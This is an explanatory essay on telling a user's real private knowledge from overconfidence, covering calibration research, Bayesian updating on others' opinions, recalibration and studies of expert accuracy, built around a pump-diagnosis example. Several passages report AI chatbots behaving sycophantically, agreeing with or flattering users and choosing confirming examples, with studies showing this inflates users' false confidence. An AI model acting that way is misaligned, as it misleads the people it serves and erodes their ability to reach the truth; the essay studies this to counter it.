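# Telling a user's real private knowledge from overconfidence

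## What it means for a user to know something the assistant does not

Users often contradict AI assistants. Sometimes the user has information the assistant lacks, and sometimes the user has no extra information and is just more confident than the evidence justifies. The two cases can look identical in a chat. Psychologists and forecasters have worked on parts of this problem for decades, and AI researchers have taken it up more recently.

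A maintenance engineer at a factory asks an assistant why a pump keeps vibrating and losing pressure. From the symptoms the engineer typed, the assistant thinks the most likely cause is a clogged inlet strainer, which would make the pump shake by letting too little liquid reach it. The engineer replies that the bearing is failing, "90% sure". The assistant still thinks that is unlikely, but it has to recommend something. Cleaning the strainer takes an hour, while replacing the bearing puts the pump out of service for a day. However, if the bearing is failing and seizes while the pump is running, it can wreck the shaft.

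### What the engineer may know

The engineer is the assistant's *principal*, a person on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose instructions it follows. The principal is usually the user, but can also be someone who oversees the system. As the principal, the engineer decides what happens to the pump, but that authority doesn't make the engineer right about what is wrong with it. The assistant can order the bearing as instructed and still tell the engineer that it expects the old one to be fine.

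*Private knowledge* is relevant information that the user has and the assistant lacks. Some of it is facts the user has observed. The engineer may have heard the pump grinding, or read in the service log that the last crew fitted the bearing without grease. Once the engineer types these facts, they are no longer private. The assistant can then weigh them directly, and how sure the engineer sounds matters much less.

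Judgement trained by experience is harder to communicate. An engineer who has opened two hundred pumps may recognise a failing bearing by ear without being able to say what in the sound indicates the fault. The assistant can ask, but it gets back only a conclusion, and most of the difficulty lies in estimating how reliable this person's conclusions are.

### How well "90% sure" holds up

A person's stated probabilities can be good or bad in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove right. If an engineer is well calibrated, nine in ten of the diagnoses she calls 90% sure should turn out correct. *Discrimination* is how well the probabilities separate what proves true from what proves false. Suppose bearings cause three in ten pump failures at the plant. An engineer who puts the chance of a bearing fault at 30% for every failure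 is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates don't help anyone tell which failures the bearings caused. If she instead says 95% whenever the bearing is at fault and 70% whenever it isn't, she is badly calibrated, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can tell the two cases apart every time.

The sense of overconfidence that matters most here is poor calibration, but researchers have used the word for three different things. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) sorted the empirical studies by which of the three they measured. About 64% measured overestimation, which is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz answers right but got only three. About 5% measured overplacement, which is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student thinks she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. The other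 31% or so measured overprecision, which is excess certainty in one's beliefs. The usual test asks people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a certain number, such as the length of the Nile. Those ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

The engineer could have any of these faults without the others. They might remember a better record of past diagnoses than the log shows, think too highly of themselves compared with the other engineers on site, or put 90% on a diagnosis that deserves 60%. The assistant has to worry about the third fault, so from here on "overconfidence" means being surer of one's answers than their accuracy warrants. Moore and Healy point out that overestimation and overprecision are the same for a yes-or-no claim like the engineer's, because being too sure that the bearing is at fault means overrating one's chance of having diagnosed it correctly.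 Overplacement remains separate, since even the best engineer on site can be overconfident about the bearing.

In tests, people's stated certainty usually exceeds their accuracy. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported that, in the early research, answers people rated 90% likely to be right were typically right about 75% of the time, and answers they were absolutely certain of were wrong about 20% of the time. People were willing to bet money on the answers they were certain of. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, has since collected more than 63,000 probability judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials, on statements such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements the officials rated 90% likely to be true were true 58% of the time. Officials who answered in words did little better, and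 what they called "almost certain" was false 32% of the time. These were quick survey answers, as messages to an assistant often are, and Friedman treats them as a measure of intuition, not of considered professional work.

People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy had 82 people each take eighteen quizzes of ten questions. On the easy quizzes, people scored 8.86 on average and thought they had scored 8.64. On the hard ones, they scored 0.71 and thought they had scored 1.50.

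The explanation Moore and Healy offer needs no vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has an expectation from beforehand and a gut feeling from afterwards. Because the gut feeling is unreliable, a sensible estimate mixes the two:

estimated score = α × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − α) × (gut feeling afterwards)

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the noise in the gut feeling. If α is 0.2, a person who expected a 5 estimates 1.8 after a quiz that felt like a 1, and 8.2 after a quiz that felt like a 9. People know even less about other people's scores than about their own, so they pull those estimates further towards the middle. As a result, on hard quizzes people overestimate their own score and also believe they did worse than everyone else.

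Studies keep finding this effect. *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* found a marked version of it, with people giving low confidence to questions they mostly got right. But some of the overestimation may come from how researchers pick their questions. Moore and Healy discuss older work in which overestimation shrinks when the questions are drawn at random from a class of problems that people know well. This helps the engineer's case, since faults at one's own plant are more familiar than facts like the length of the Nile. However, the faults that lead an engineer to consult an assistant are probably the harder ones.

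Not everyone is overconfident. The survey *Do opinion leaders know more?* tested 2,022 people on nine statements about agriculture and classed 51.7% of them as overconfident and nearly 29% as underconfident. An assistant that discounted every confident user's claims by a fixed amount would misjudge many of those users.

### Informed and overconfident at once

The engineer can have private knowledge and still be overconfident. Private knowledge is the information a person has to go on, and overconfidence concerns the number the person attaches to it. The data suggest that people commonly have both.

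Friedman's officials had both real knowledge and overconfidence. In their numeric answers alone, statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. That 25-point gap shows real knowledge, because the officials could tell the likelier statements from the less likely ones. But they overstated it so badly that 68% of them would have scored better by answering "50%" to everything. Ignoring their answers because they were overconfident would have meant losing that knowledge too.

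McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, set up a more direct comparison. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% ranges on questions about the university and questions about the IT industry, so that each group was expert on one set and novice on the other. Where the answer was a percentage, the experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the novices' ranges 41%, which is no reliable difference. The experts' ranges were nevertheless better. They were narrower, and their midpoints lay closer to the truth. In effect the experts had spent their extra knowledge on tighter ranges and kept the same rate of misses. (Where the answer was a quantity, they did somewhat better than novices, at 43% against 36%.)

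Outsiders don't expect this result. When the researchers described the task to 136 other students, the students predicted that experts' ranges would contain the truth about 75% of the time. They predicted 48% for novices, which was close to the actual rate.

The experiment's results may be slightly unfair to someone like the engineer, because it tested knowledge of a subject rather than practice at a particular judgement. Students do not estimate enrolment percentages for a living, whereas the engineer diagnoses pumps as a job and gets to see what was inside. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, which covered climate science, psychological statistics and investment, found experts less overconfident than nonexperts overall. But the experts' discrimination was about as low as the nonexperts', and they were at least as confident in their wrong answers.

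So there are four cases, depending on whether the engineer has private knowledge and whether the engineer is overconfident.

| | Calibrated | Overconfident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Informed** | Has heard the grinding, says "90% sure", and is right nine times in ten when talking like that | Has heard the grinding, says "90% sure", and is right perhaps seven times in ten |
| **Uninformed** | Has only the symptoms in the chat, and says "could be the bearing, hard to tell" | Has only the symptoms in the chat, says "90% sure", and is right no more often than those symptoms would suggest |

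Three of these engineers write "90% sure". The calibrated, uninformed engineer does not, because the symptoms in the chat make the diagnosis unlikely, and someone who has only those symptoms and weighs them properly will not reach 90%. The statement should therefore count as evidence that the bearing is failing. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often people would write it if the bearing were failing with how often they would if it were not. But overconfident engineers are common, and they may write it whether or not they have heard anything. Discovering that the engineer is overconfident therefore doesn't settle whether they heard something. An assistant could cut the 90% to 70% and still have good reason to look at the bearing.

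All this assumes that the assistant is right when it judges something unlikely, but the assistant may be the overconfident one, or both it and the user may be. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI models that read brain scans, cites earlier work that found that the confidence language models state is often too high and only weakly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### Two errors and what they cost

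The assistant can defer to a belief that has no evidence behind it. For example, an engineer might blame a pump's bearing when the real problem is a clogged strainer. If the assistant agrees, the crew loses a day stripping the pump, finds the bearing sound, and still has a clogged strainer. The assistant's agreement also looks to the engineer like a second opinion, though it only repeats the engineer's own. AI researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant gives a user's view more weight than its evidence deserves, or agrees in order to please.

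Deferring to people who do know something can also go wrong if one accepts their certainty as well. McKenzie and colleagues retell the case of a leading US manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales and used it to plan the capacity of a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet the demand. The marketing staff presumably knew the market better than the planners did, but the planners were wrong to trust that the range was wide enough.

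The opposite error is to dismiss a well-founded belief. The engineer cleans the strainer as the assistant advised and restarts the pump, and the bearing seizes. The assistant has wasted information that only the engineer had. If it brushes aside a user's observations a few times, the user will probably stop sharing them.

Language models have shown a version of this error. *AssertBench* (2025) tested whether models keep to their view of a fact when a user presents it as true or as false. Most of them held their view more firmly on facts they had misjudged when asked neutrally than on facts they had judged correctly. The models tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are now old. For the engineer, this pattern is close to the worst possible, because the model resists most where its own knowledge is weakest.

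Reducing one error can also increase the other. When users state a belief based on a false claim, models often correct the claim without acknowledging that the user holds the belief, according to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026). An instruction can suppress the unwanted fact-checking, but it could also suppress corrections that the user needs.

Which error is worse depends on the job. Because the strainer takes an hour and the bearing takes a day, checking the strainer first may be sensible even if the engineer is probably right, as long as nobody restarts the pump on a bearing that might seize.

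The assistant must work out which of the four engineers is typing before it can decide whether the person's view should change the answer. It weighs the statement on its own as evidence, considers the person's field and position, scores past answers where it has them, and asks test questions where it can. It also allows for how little a short record shows.

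## How much a confident statement should move the assistant's estimate

Before the engineer replies, the assistant puts the chance that the bearing is failing at 0.30, the share of pump failures at the plant that bearings cause. The engineer then replies, "90% sure." Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much the reply should change the assistant's estimate. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 0.30 is odds of 3/7.

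new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To get back to a probability, divide the new odds by one plus the new odds.

The likelihood ratio is how often this engineer says such things about failing bearings, divided by how often they say them about healthy ones. The rule has no term for how sure the engineer sounds.

### The engineer's message in numbers

Suppose the assistant takes the engineer at their word. "90% sure" means odds of 9 to 1. If the engineer thought the odds were even before looking at the pump, whatever they saw or heard must have multiplied those odds by 9, which is the likelihood ratio. The assistant's odds then go from 3/7 to 27/7, and its estimate rises to 0.79.

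Suppose that people who write "90% sure" are right only 70% of the time, on questions where the claim starts out as likely to be true as false. The ratio is 70 to 30, or 7/3, and the estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.50. If the engineer blames the bearing every time a pump shakes, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.30.

| Says it when the bearing is failing | Says it when the bearing is sound | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
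| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of the time | 10% of the time | 9 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 30% | 7/3 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.90 |

The last row describes an engineer who seldom commits to a diagnosis. They miss most failing bearings, but when they do name one, the assistant should raise its estimate more than it would for anyone else in the table.

The assumption of even odds matters a lot. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, work out when multiplying your odds by another person's has the same effect as learning that person's evidence. They imagine two friends who each flip the same coin 20 times in private. The first gets 5 heads and the second gets 15. If the first friend multiplies their two sets of probabilities for the coin's bias, the result is exactly the same as if she had seen 20 heads in 40 flips. This works because the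 flips are independent and the second friend began with no leaning towards any particular bias. If the second friend had begun with a leaning, the first would have to divide it out.

The engineer may well have doubted at first that the bearing was at fault, because they know as well as the assistant does that bearings are rarely to blame. If they started at 0.30, as the assistant did, and ended at 0.90, their evidence multiplied the odds by 21, and the assistant should adopt their 0.90. Similarly, if the 70% is the engineer's hit rate on failures at this plant, it already allows for how rare bearing faults are, and the new estimate is 0.70. Multiplying it into the assistant's starting odds of 3/7 would count that rarity twice.

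Averaging the two estimates would give 0.60. However, *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) points out that an average can never go beyond the more extreme of the two opinions, and that the updated estimate sometimes should. If two people watch a horse race and each is 80% sure that the same horse won, each should become surer on hearing the other. Averaging leaves them at 0.80, while multiplying their odds takes them to 0.94. Averaging can even move the assistant the wrong way. If the assistant were at 0.80 and the engineer, on separate evidence, said 70%, the average would fall to 0.75 although both had found reasons to suspect the bearing.

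### Whose likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists have long disagreed about how an expert's statement should change a juror's estimate. Many hold that an examiner should report a likelihood ratio for evidence such as glass fragments on a suspect's clothes, and that jurors should multiply their own odds by it. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, object that the ratio is the examiner's opinion, so this mixes two people's beliefs in one equation. A juror who follows Bayes' rule has to ask how likely this examiner was to report that ratio if the glass came from the broken window, and how likely if it came from somewhere else.

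Lund and Iyer write that this question "strips the offered opinion of its literal meaning". The examiner can report a number, a phrase or a mark on a private scale, as long as the juror knows how each correlates with the truth. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes the general approach similarly, treating the opinion as data and the probabilities the listener attaches to it as the listener's model of the expert.

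So an assistant is right to move its estimate somewhat towards the user's view. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a shift as sycophancy only to the extent that it exceeds the shift the same opinion would cause if it came from a third party.

### Recalibration

If the assistant knows how often the engineer's "90% sure" claims are right, it can recalibrate them by using that rate in place of the stated figure. The simplest way to find the rate is to collect the engineer's past "90% sure" claims and count how many were right. If 70% were, the assistant treats new "90% sure" claims as 70% likely. It adjusts "60%" and every other figure the engineer uses in the same way, each from its own record.

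With too few past answers to fill in every figure separately, one number can do the job. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, gives a formula for an expert who shares the listener's starting estimate and has no general leaning towards yes or no:

log(recalibrated odds) = κ × log(stated odds) + (1 − κ) × log(starting odds)

The coefficient κ measures how far to trust an expert's stated confidence. The listener adopts the expert's figure when κ is 1 and ignores it when κ is 0. κ is below 1 for overconfident experts and above 1 for underconfident ones. If the listener starts with an estimate of 0.30 and κ is 0.5, hearing "90% sure" raises the estimate to 0.66, while hearing "60% sure" raises it to 0.44.

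Those two statements still differ after the correction, which is why recalibration preserves what an overconfident person knows. It makes the engineer's stated confidence less extreme but keeps the cases in the same order, so a listener can still tell which ones the engineer finds convincing and which doubtful. A listener could correct the officials in Friedman's survey the same way and keep what they knew, whereas ignoring them would mean setting κ to 0.

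The assistant needs a separate correction for people who lean towards one answer whatever they see. Easwaran and colleagues use the example of a basketball fan who is too hopeful about the home team. They suggest choosing a break-even point and measuring the person's stated probabilities against it. The break-even point is the stated probability that the listener treats as no evidence either way. Suppose the engineer tends to suspect bearings and says "70%" when they have nothing to go on. Their "90%" then has a ratio of 9 divided by 7/3, or about 3.9, and the assistant's estimate goes to 0.62. If they would say "90%" with nothing to go on, the ratio is 1 and the estimate doesn't change.

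Recalibration can't add knowledge that the person lacks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of language models as forecasters, compared recalibrating one forecaster with combining two. The best recalibrated forecaster matched or beat the best combination in only 2 of 16 comparisons. The engineer and the assistant are also a pair, and the gain from combining their estimates depends on each knowing something the other doesn't.

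### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying odds is right only when the engineer's evidence is separate from what the assistant has already used. Suppose the assistant finds a bulletin in which the manufacturer warns that bearings in this model wear out early. The assistant gives the bulletin a ratio of 3 and raises its estimate from 0.30 to 0.56. Then the engineer writes "90% sure", and the assistant applies the face-value ratio of 9 and gets 0.92.

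But the engineer has read the bulletin too. If the bulletin accounts for a factor of 3 in their confidence, only the other factor of 3 is new evidence, perhaps from the grinding they heard, and the right estimate is 0.79. If the bulletin is all they have, the assistant should stay at 0.56. The assistant can often find out which is true by asking the engineer why they are confident.

The error grows with more people. If three of the engineer's colleagues have each read only the bulletin, and the assistant gives each of them a ratio of 3, its estimate rises from 0.56 to 0.97 even though it has learned nothing new. In Kahn's model, when experts are equally good and their forecasts are correlated even after allowing for the true answer, a group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent experts, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, a whole maintenance department is worth less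 than two independent engineers.

Conversation creates the same problem, because after people talk, each person's estimate also reflects the other's evidence. Easwaran and colleagues describe someone whose estimate is 0.80 and who has two peers at 0.60. If the peers confer first, each moves to 0.69. If the first person then treats the peers' estimates as independent, the result is 0.95, when the evidence supports only 0.90. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving each peer half weight, which brings the result back to 0.90.

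### When the confidence came from the assistant

Suppose the engineer first wrote that they were 60% sure it was the bearing, and the assistant answered agreeably with some typical signs of bearing wear. Now the engineer writes "90% sure". Taken at face value, that moves the assistant's estimate to 0.79. But if the engineer learned nothing new about the pump in between, the increase came from the assistant's own agreement. Only the original 60% is evidence, with a ratio of 1.5, and the estimate should be 0.39.

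Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a sycophantic chatbot can make even a user who reasons perfectly overconfident. The user forms a hypothesis from some first evidence and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with examples drawn from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true, rather than from the world as it is. The user doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' rule as usual. Across many users, the average probability given to each hypothesis stays the same, so as a group they get no closer to the truth. But a user who keeps getting examples chosen to fit one hypothesis grows more certain of it.

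Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people's first guess in such puzzles is narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got a new sequence from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Some of the chatbots had instructions to confirm the guess, some to contradict it, and some to give random even numbers regardless of the guess. Others had no instructions about which sequences to choose, but one group of these had instructions to be flattering.

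| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Contradicts the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Flatters the user | 11.8% | not reported |
| Confirms the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Users' confidence rose by only 5.4 points, but the confidence of people who saw random examples fell by 57 points over the same three rounds. Most of the damage was therefore confidence that should have fallen and didn't. An assistant that only watches for users becoming more confident would miss it. The chatbot that contradicted people had a higher success rate than the confirming one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Examples chosen without regard to the guess clearly helped.

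The puzzle is abstract and had no stakes, and an engineer with a real pump can go and look, but the effect could still grow over a longer conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations of 100 rounds in which a perfectly rational user starts undecided between a truth and a falsehood. With a chatbot that always picked the most agreeable reply and could make things up, the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood in half the runs and just as sure of the truth in the other half. When such a user says they are 99% sure, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't move the assistant's estimate.

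Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. An assistant therefore can't rule out that it contributed to the problem by checking that everything it told the engineer was accurate. It does better to go back to what the engineer said before the assistant first gave an opinion, and add only what the engineer has since learned elsewhere.

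### When nobody knows the rates

All these calculations need two rates that the assistant usually doesn't have. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of a professor from a distant university whom you have just met. You can't already have a view on how likely she would be to hold each possible opinion if a given claim were true, so you have nothing to put into Bayes' rule. They propose multiplying the odds as a workable shortcut. For the engineer, though, this means assuming a ratio of 9, which is generous given how often people who say they are "90% sure" turn out to be wrong.

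Lund and Iyer describe a more cautious listener, who hears an examiner declare a match but has no record of the examiner's work. The listener assumes only that the examiner declares matches more often when they are real than when they are not, and treats every pair of rates that fits this as equally likely. This gives a ratio of 2, which for the engineer would mean an estimate of 0.46. If tests then show the examiner declaring a match in 95% of real cases and 5% of false ones, the ratio rises towards 19 as the tests accumulate. Without the assumption that the examiner does better than chance, the starting ratio would be 1 instead of 2.

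An assistant can also work with a range. Say the engineer would write "90% sure" for between 50% and 90% of failing bearings, and for between 5% and 50% of sound ones. The ratio then lies between 1 and 18, and the estimate between 0.30 and 0.89. That is too wide to be much help, and the limits are guesses. But the assistant has to answer the engineer somehow, and it assumes a ratio even if it doesn't state one. If it ignores the message, it assumes a ratio of 1, and if it takes the message at face value, it assumes 9.

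The assistant should first find out how often the engineer raises false alarms, because these matter more to the estimate than the engineer's successes. Narrowing the rate for sound bearings to between 10% and 20% puts the estimate between 0.52 and 0.79, whereas with the rate for failing bearings narrowed to between 70% and 80%, it could still be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.87. A log that records only the failing bearings the engineer caught therefore omits the false alarms, which are the more useful cases. Even a full log may hold too few cases to estimate either rate precisely. In a first conversation there is no log, so the assistant has to start from what it can learn about the engineer's job.

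## What a person's field, position and credentials reveal

People don't have to be experts to know something the assistant doesn't. An engineer works beside the pump, while the assistant has only what the engineer typed, so it has reason to listen whatever the engineer's qualifications are. Patients know where it hurts, programmers can run the code and read the error, and lawyers have met the client.

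### Observations and theories

People with this kind of access usually mix observations, such as "The noise started after Tuesday's restart", with theories, such as "these bearings never last two years". The observation deserves more weight because people seldom report a noise that never happened, so the assistant can treat the report as nearly as good as the fact. To accept the theory, it has to trust that the engineer has generalised well from the pumps they happen to remember. The assistant has also probably read a great deal about bearing wear, so the theory may repeat evidence it has already counted, while the report of Tuesday's noise is new information.

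An observation can still fit more than one cause. A grinding noise from a pump may come from a worn bearing, or from a clogged inlet strainer, which can make vapour bubbles form in the starved liquid and collapse with a rattle like gravel. An office manager's report of the noise does little to show which is the cause. An experienced mechanic may be able to tell the two noises apart, but then the assistant is relying on the mechanic's judgement as well as their hearing.

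A user's typed description, which is all the assistant has, also loses some of what a skilled person perceives. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of its visible features, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when they saw the photograph afterwards.

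Sometimes the right questions recover what the description left out. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but researchers identified a range of cues by taking them through specific incidents. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so anyone who checked the nurses' judgments against the adult signs would have wrongly corrected them. An assistant can use the same method by asking "What did you notice first, the last time a bearing failed?" instead of "How do you know?"

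Being close to events doesn't always improve a person's predictions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of research on finding good forecasters, describes a study of physicians who predicted the results of clinical trials. Those who worked on a trial did slightly worse than outside observers at predicting whether its treatment would work, though the difference was not statistically significant. So the assistant has to ask what exactly the person has access to. The engineer who hears the pump still can't see inside the bearing housing, and has no special knowledge of whether the manufacturer will still be making the part in ten years.

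### Where experience produces skill

If the engineer is offering a trained judgement, the assistant has to consider whether their kind of work trains people well. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to this question from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell how each would turn out. The training school's results showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as certain about each new candidate. Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who could often tell when a house was about to collapse. They usually thought of a single course of action, ran through it in their heads, and carried it out if they saw nothing wrong with it.

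Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about most things, but after several years of work they concluded that intuition becomes skilled under two conditions. The first is a regular environment, one with stable links between things a person can notice and what happens next. A building about to collapse in a fire very likely gives some early sign. A share about to rise probably gives no public sign, because if it did, the price would already have gone up. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but win over time.

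The second condition is a chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients he suspected, and each case seemed to confirm his hunches.

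Confidence can't substitute for these conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, it often depends much more on how consistent a person's information is than on how good it is. Several weak reports that repeat each other can therefore leave someone very sure. People also can't tell by introspection whether a hunch comes from skill or from a rough mental shortcut.

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that an expert's competence depends as much on the task as on the person. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found them flawed, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static subjects, such as physics, and found them impressive. Shanteau listed the task features associated with good and poor performance, with examples of professions for each, which helps explain how both groups could be right.

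| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
| --- | --- |
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree about it |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
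| Feedback available | No feedback |
| Objective analysis possible | Only subjective analysis |
| Problem splits into parts | Problem doesn't split |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |
| *Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts* | *Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts* |

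Nurses, physicians and auditors have been found to be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed and have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced. Both the analyst and anyone listening will find it hard to see where the skill ends. An assistant that considers only whether the person is an expert will miss this limit. It needs to know whether the person has practised this particular judgement and found out how it turned out.

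### What Kahneman and Klein left open

Kahneman and Klein still had different hunches about how often professional intuition fails, and they had different professionals in mind when they thought about overconfidence. Klein's included weather forecasters, logistics specialists and engineers, who typically refuse to give opinions outside their own area. He suspected that the personal risk of getting something wrong helped keep them careful. Kahneman thought of psychotherapists, finance professionals and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and may then feel just as sure about long-term ones, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. A maintenance engineer belongs with Klein's group when diagnosing today's fault, but perhaps with Kahneman's when predicting how long the repaired pump will last.

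Kahneman tended to see people's resistance to statistical formulas as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the formulas. But they agreed about the evidence. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas beat human judges in 63, did about equally well in 65, and lost in 8. Kahneman and Klein take this to show that people do worse than formulas where cues are weak, since a formula can pick up a faint regularity and apply it the same way every time. In such a field, the assistant should keep its estimate closer to how often each outcome occurred in past cases. Where cues are strong and people get good feedback, it can give more weight to the person's judgment.

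Kahneman's colleagues tend to identify experts by comparing a professional's accuracy with that of the best available formula, while Klein's usually ask others in the profession who is good. An assistant will often have evidence closer to peer opinion, such as a senior title or a remark that everyone on site asks this engineer first, so it matters whether colleagues judge each other well.

### Standing among colleagues

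In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this on 123 life scientists at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, on topics that included biosecurity, public health, weeds and frogs. Participants introduced themselves briefly, in some workshops for only about a minute. Everyone then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and each of the others would answer questions on the topic. They answered between five and ten questions whose answers the researchers knew, discussed the group's answers, and answered again.

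The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Across the workshops, self-ratings correlated with colleagues' ratings at between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Colleagues' ratings also rose with years of experience, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. But colleagues' ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlation with it ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 on the first answers and from −0.12 to 0.47 on the second, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. (Here and below, a positive correlation with accuracy means that people with more of the trait did better.)

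Burgman and colleagues conclude that qualifications, track record and experience are often poor guides to performance. But their data are consistent with a small benefit. With 13 people, as in the smallest workshop, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and a handful of questions gives only a rough measure of anyone's accuracy. The six correlations, weighted by the number of people, average about 0.18 in both rounds. So standing among colleagues may help predict performance, but far less than the participants thought. After discussion, a group's average answer was at least about as accurate as its most highly regarded member's answer.

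### Who predicts experimental results

The clearest test of several kinds of expertise at once comes from an economics paper, *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016). Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys in alternation for ten minutes, scoring a point each time. The experiment used 18 different arrangements, such as extra pay per hundred points or a donation to charity. DellaVigna and Pope gave 208 academic experts the average scores for three of the arrangements and asked them to predict the average scores for the other 15.

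Seniority didn't make experts more accurate. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and more-cited researchers did slightly worse than less-cited ones, but neither pattern was statistically significant once the analysis included rank, citations and field together. Experts who had written a paper on the topic of a particular arrangement predicted it no better, and the estimate ruled out a gain of more than 8 points, about 5% of the average error. Experience using the same online workers in their own research made no difference either.

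The 15 most-cited experts were, if anything, less accurate than the rest, although the experts had expected the opposite. PhD students did as well as the experts, who had expected them to do clearly worse.

A much larger collection of forecasts shows a similar pattern. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people at predicting research results, but found no gain from expertise in the relevant field. They studied all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects such forecasts. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts.

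Predicting the results of motivation experiments is hard to learn from experience. Each experiment is new, it concerns behaviour, and researchers had rarely recorded their predictions, so they had little feedback on them. Most of these features are ones that Shanteau's list links to poor expert performance. The results therefore apply better to a user predicting how customers will respond to a new price than to one diagnosing a faulty pump.

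### Credentials, confidence and written reasons

Atanasov and Himmelstein gathered 89 correlations from 16 papers, mostly on forecasts of political and economic events, and added their own analysis of 515 people in a large forecasting tournament. The table gives the correlations an assistant might be able to use. Where it lists two figures, they come from different groups of people.

| What the assistant might notice | Correlation with accuracy |
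| --- | --- |
| More education | 0.13 and 0.03 |
| Higher h-index, a measure of a researcher's publications and citations | 0.15 and 0.00 |
| Higher rating of one's own expertise | 0.00 |
| More confidence | −0.20 |
| Longer written reasons | 0.12 and 0.22 |
| Reasons that set opposing considerations against each other | 0.20 and 0.28 |
| Reasons that mention a comparison class | 0.18 and 0.32 |
| Reasons that cite more sources | 0.25 |
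| Reasons that dwell on the future | −0.09 and −0.21 |

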